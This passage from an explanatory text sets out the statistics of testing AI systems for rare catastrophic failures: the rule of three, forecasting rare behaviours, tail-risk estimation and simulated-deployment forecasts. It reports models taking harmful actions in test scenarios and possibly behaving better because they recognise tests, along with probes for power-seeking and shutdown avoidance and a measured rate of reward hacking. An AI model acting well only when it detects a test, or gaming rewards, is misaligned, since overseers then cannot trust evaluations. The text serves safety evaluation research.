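which equals 5% when pn is about 3. With any rate above 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The *rule of three* therefore takes 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

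| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time at a million tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 26 seconds |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 minutes |
| 3 × 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 3 × 10⁹ | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 8 years |

A 99% chance of surviving ten million actions requires a risk of about 10⁻⁹ per action. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would need about three billion tests without a catastrophe before a run that takes ten days. In general, it takes about 300T such tests to show with the same confidence that T actions carry less than a 1% risk in total. Running copies in parallel can shorten the testing time, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

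Three billion tests is also a minimum. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the rule to object detection in vehicles, notes that any failure raises the number of tests needed. With one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the same conclusion takes about 4.7 billion tests.

The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Testing a billion rewordings of the same thousand emails reveals little about performance on unfamiliar emails. A reported failure rate of 0% also means little by itself. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the number of tests and the rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether there were exactly zero failures. Even ten tests with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

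#### How little a clean result can mean

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the probability of a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is about 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing a clean result should still give the higher one a probability of 44% afterward. If the two candidates are instead 1% and 0.5%, that probability falls to only 7%. Existing benchmarks can therefore provide very little evidence about rare failures, though they can provide a good deal about common ones.

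A test that separates safe from unsafe systems more sharply can be much more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against an unsafe system with probability 90% and against a safe one with probability 10%. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 random prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. This is a reason to use adversarial search, as adversarial training does, provided that the attack works on unsafe systems.

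The rule of three is a problem for learning from a heavily weighted loss. With C = 10⁹, a rule that causes a catastrophe once in 10⁹ actions has an average catastrophe loss of 1 per action, while a rule with a rate of 10⁻¹² has an average loss of 0.001. Both will almost certainly get through a million tests without a catastrophe, so the learner can't use those tests to choose between them. The survival product depends on the same unknown probabilities. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't have to measure them because it copies its mentor, but the company would find it just as hard to confirm by testing that the mentor's own risk is 10⁻⁹.

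#### Unseen kinds of failure and recognizable tests

Failures may also be of a kind that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next input produces a type of failure that testing hasn't yet found. Without further assumptions, no useful bound can exist that doesn't depend on the test results, because there could always be so many different failures, each very rare, that most are still unseen. The paper's method therefore updates its bound as results come in, and testing stops once the bound is low enough. The basic version requires test inputs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

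Models can also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In 100 simulated scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 attempted a harmful action against an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But Anthropic's more recent models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the decline comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. If a model behaves well only in tests, passing any number of them puts no bound on its failure rate in use.

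#### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A test without a failure can still show how close the system came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict failures in deployments much larger than their tests. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful response. A query with a probability of 0.1% will usually look safe in a single try, but knowing that probability helps predict failures in the larger deployment.

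The forecast works as follows.

1. Measure the failure probability p of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The forecast is that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

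| Number of queries | −ln p | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. It holds for many distributions, though not all.

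Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four models. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

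But the misses can be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants and asked whether any would lead the model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers to them may not reflect what it does when it acts freely.

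These experiments extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion actions requires six. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't cover cases where an attacker adapts to the model or a company starts using its assistant for new tasks.

#### Later methods

Several groups have since found ways to measure the small probabilities themselves with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights them to correct for the difference between the two models. Suppose the real model gives a harmful response to some query with probability 10⁻⁴ and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 samples, the real model would probably produce no harmful responses.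 The unsafe version would produce about 250, and giving each an average weight of 1/5,000 recovers the rate of 10⁻⁴. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of this size. The estimate can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful response that the real model tends to give.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without a second model. They interrupt responses partway, use the model's internal activity to judge which are most likely to end in the rare event, and devote more of their samples to continuing those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on how to score such estimates. Its scoring rule can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The company would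 want this, since an underestimate could lead it to switch on a dangerous filter.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared forecasts of how often new models would misbehave with the rates after release. To make the forecasts, they took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The new model also identified these conversations as tests far less often than it did traditional evaluations.

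The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming training rewards. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce real conditions closely enough. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They were more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the direction of those changes correctly 84% of the time.

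The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. At a million actions a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur about 30 times a day. This threshold is adequate if only average performance matters and the company can repair 30 such errors a day, but it is about 30,000 times too coarse to show that a risk is as low as 10⁻⁹. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that this kind of simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough.

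Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release. The company would track the highest failure probability it has seen so far and estimate how much longer it could run the filter at low risk. If that probability rose gradually, the engineers could retrain the filter before its first catastrophe, so the low-stakes approach could handle some dangerous errors. A sudden change, such as a misconfiguration that connects a test to the real internet, would give them no warning.
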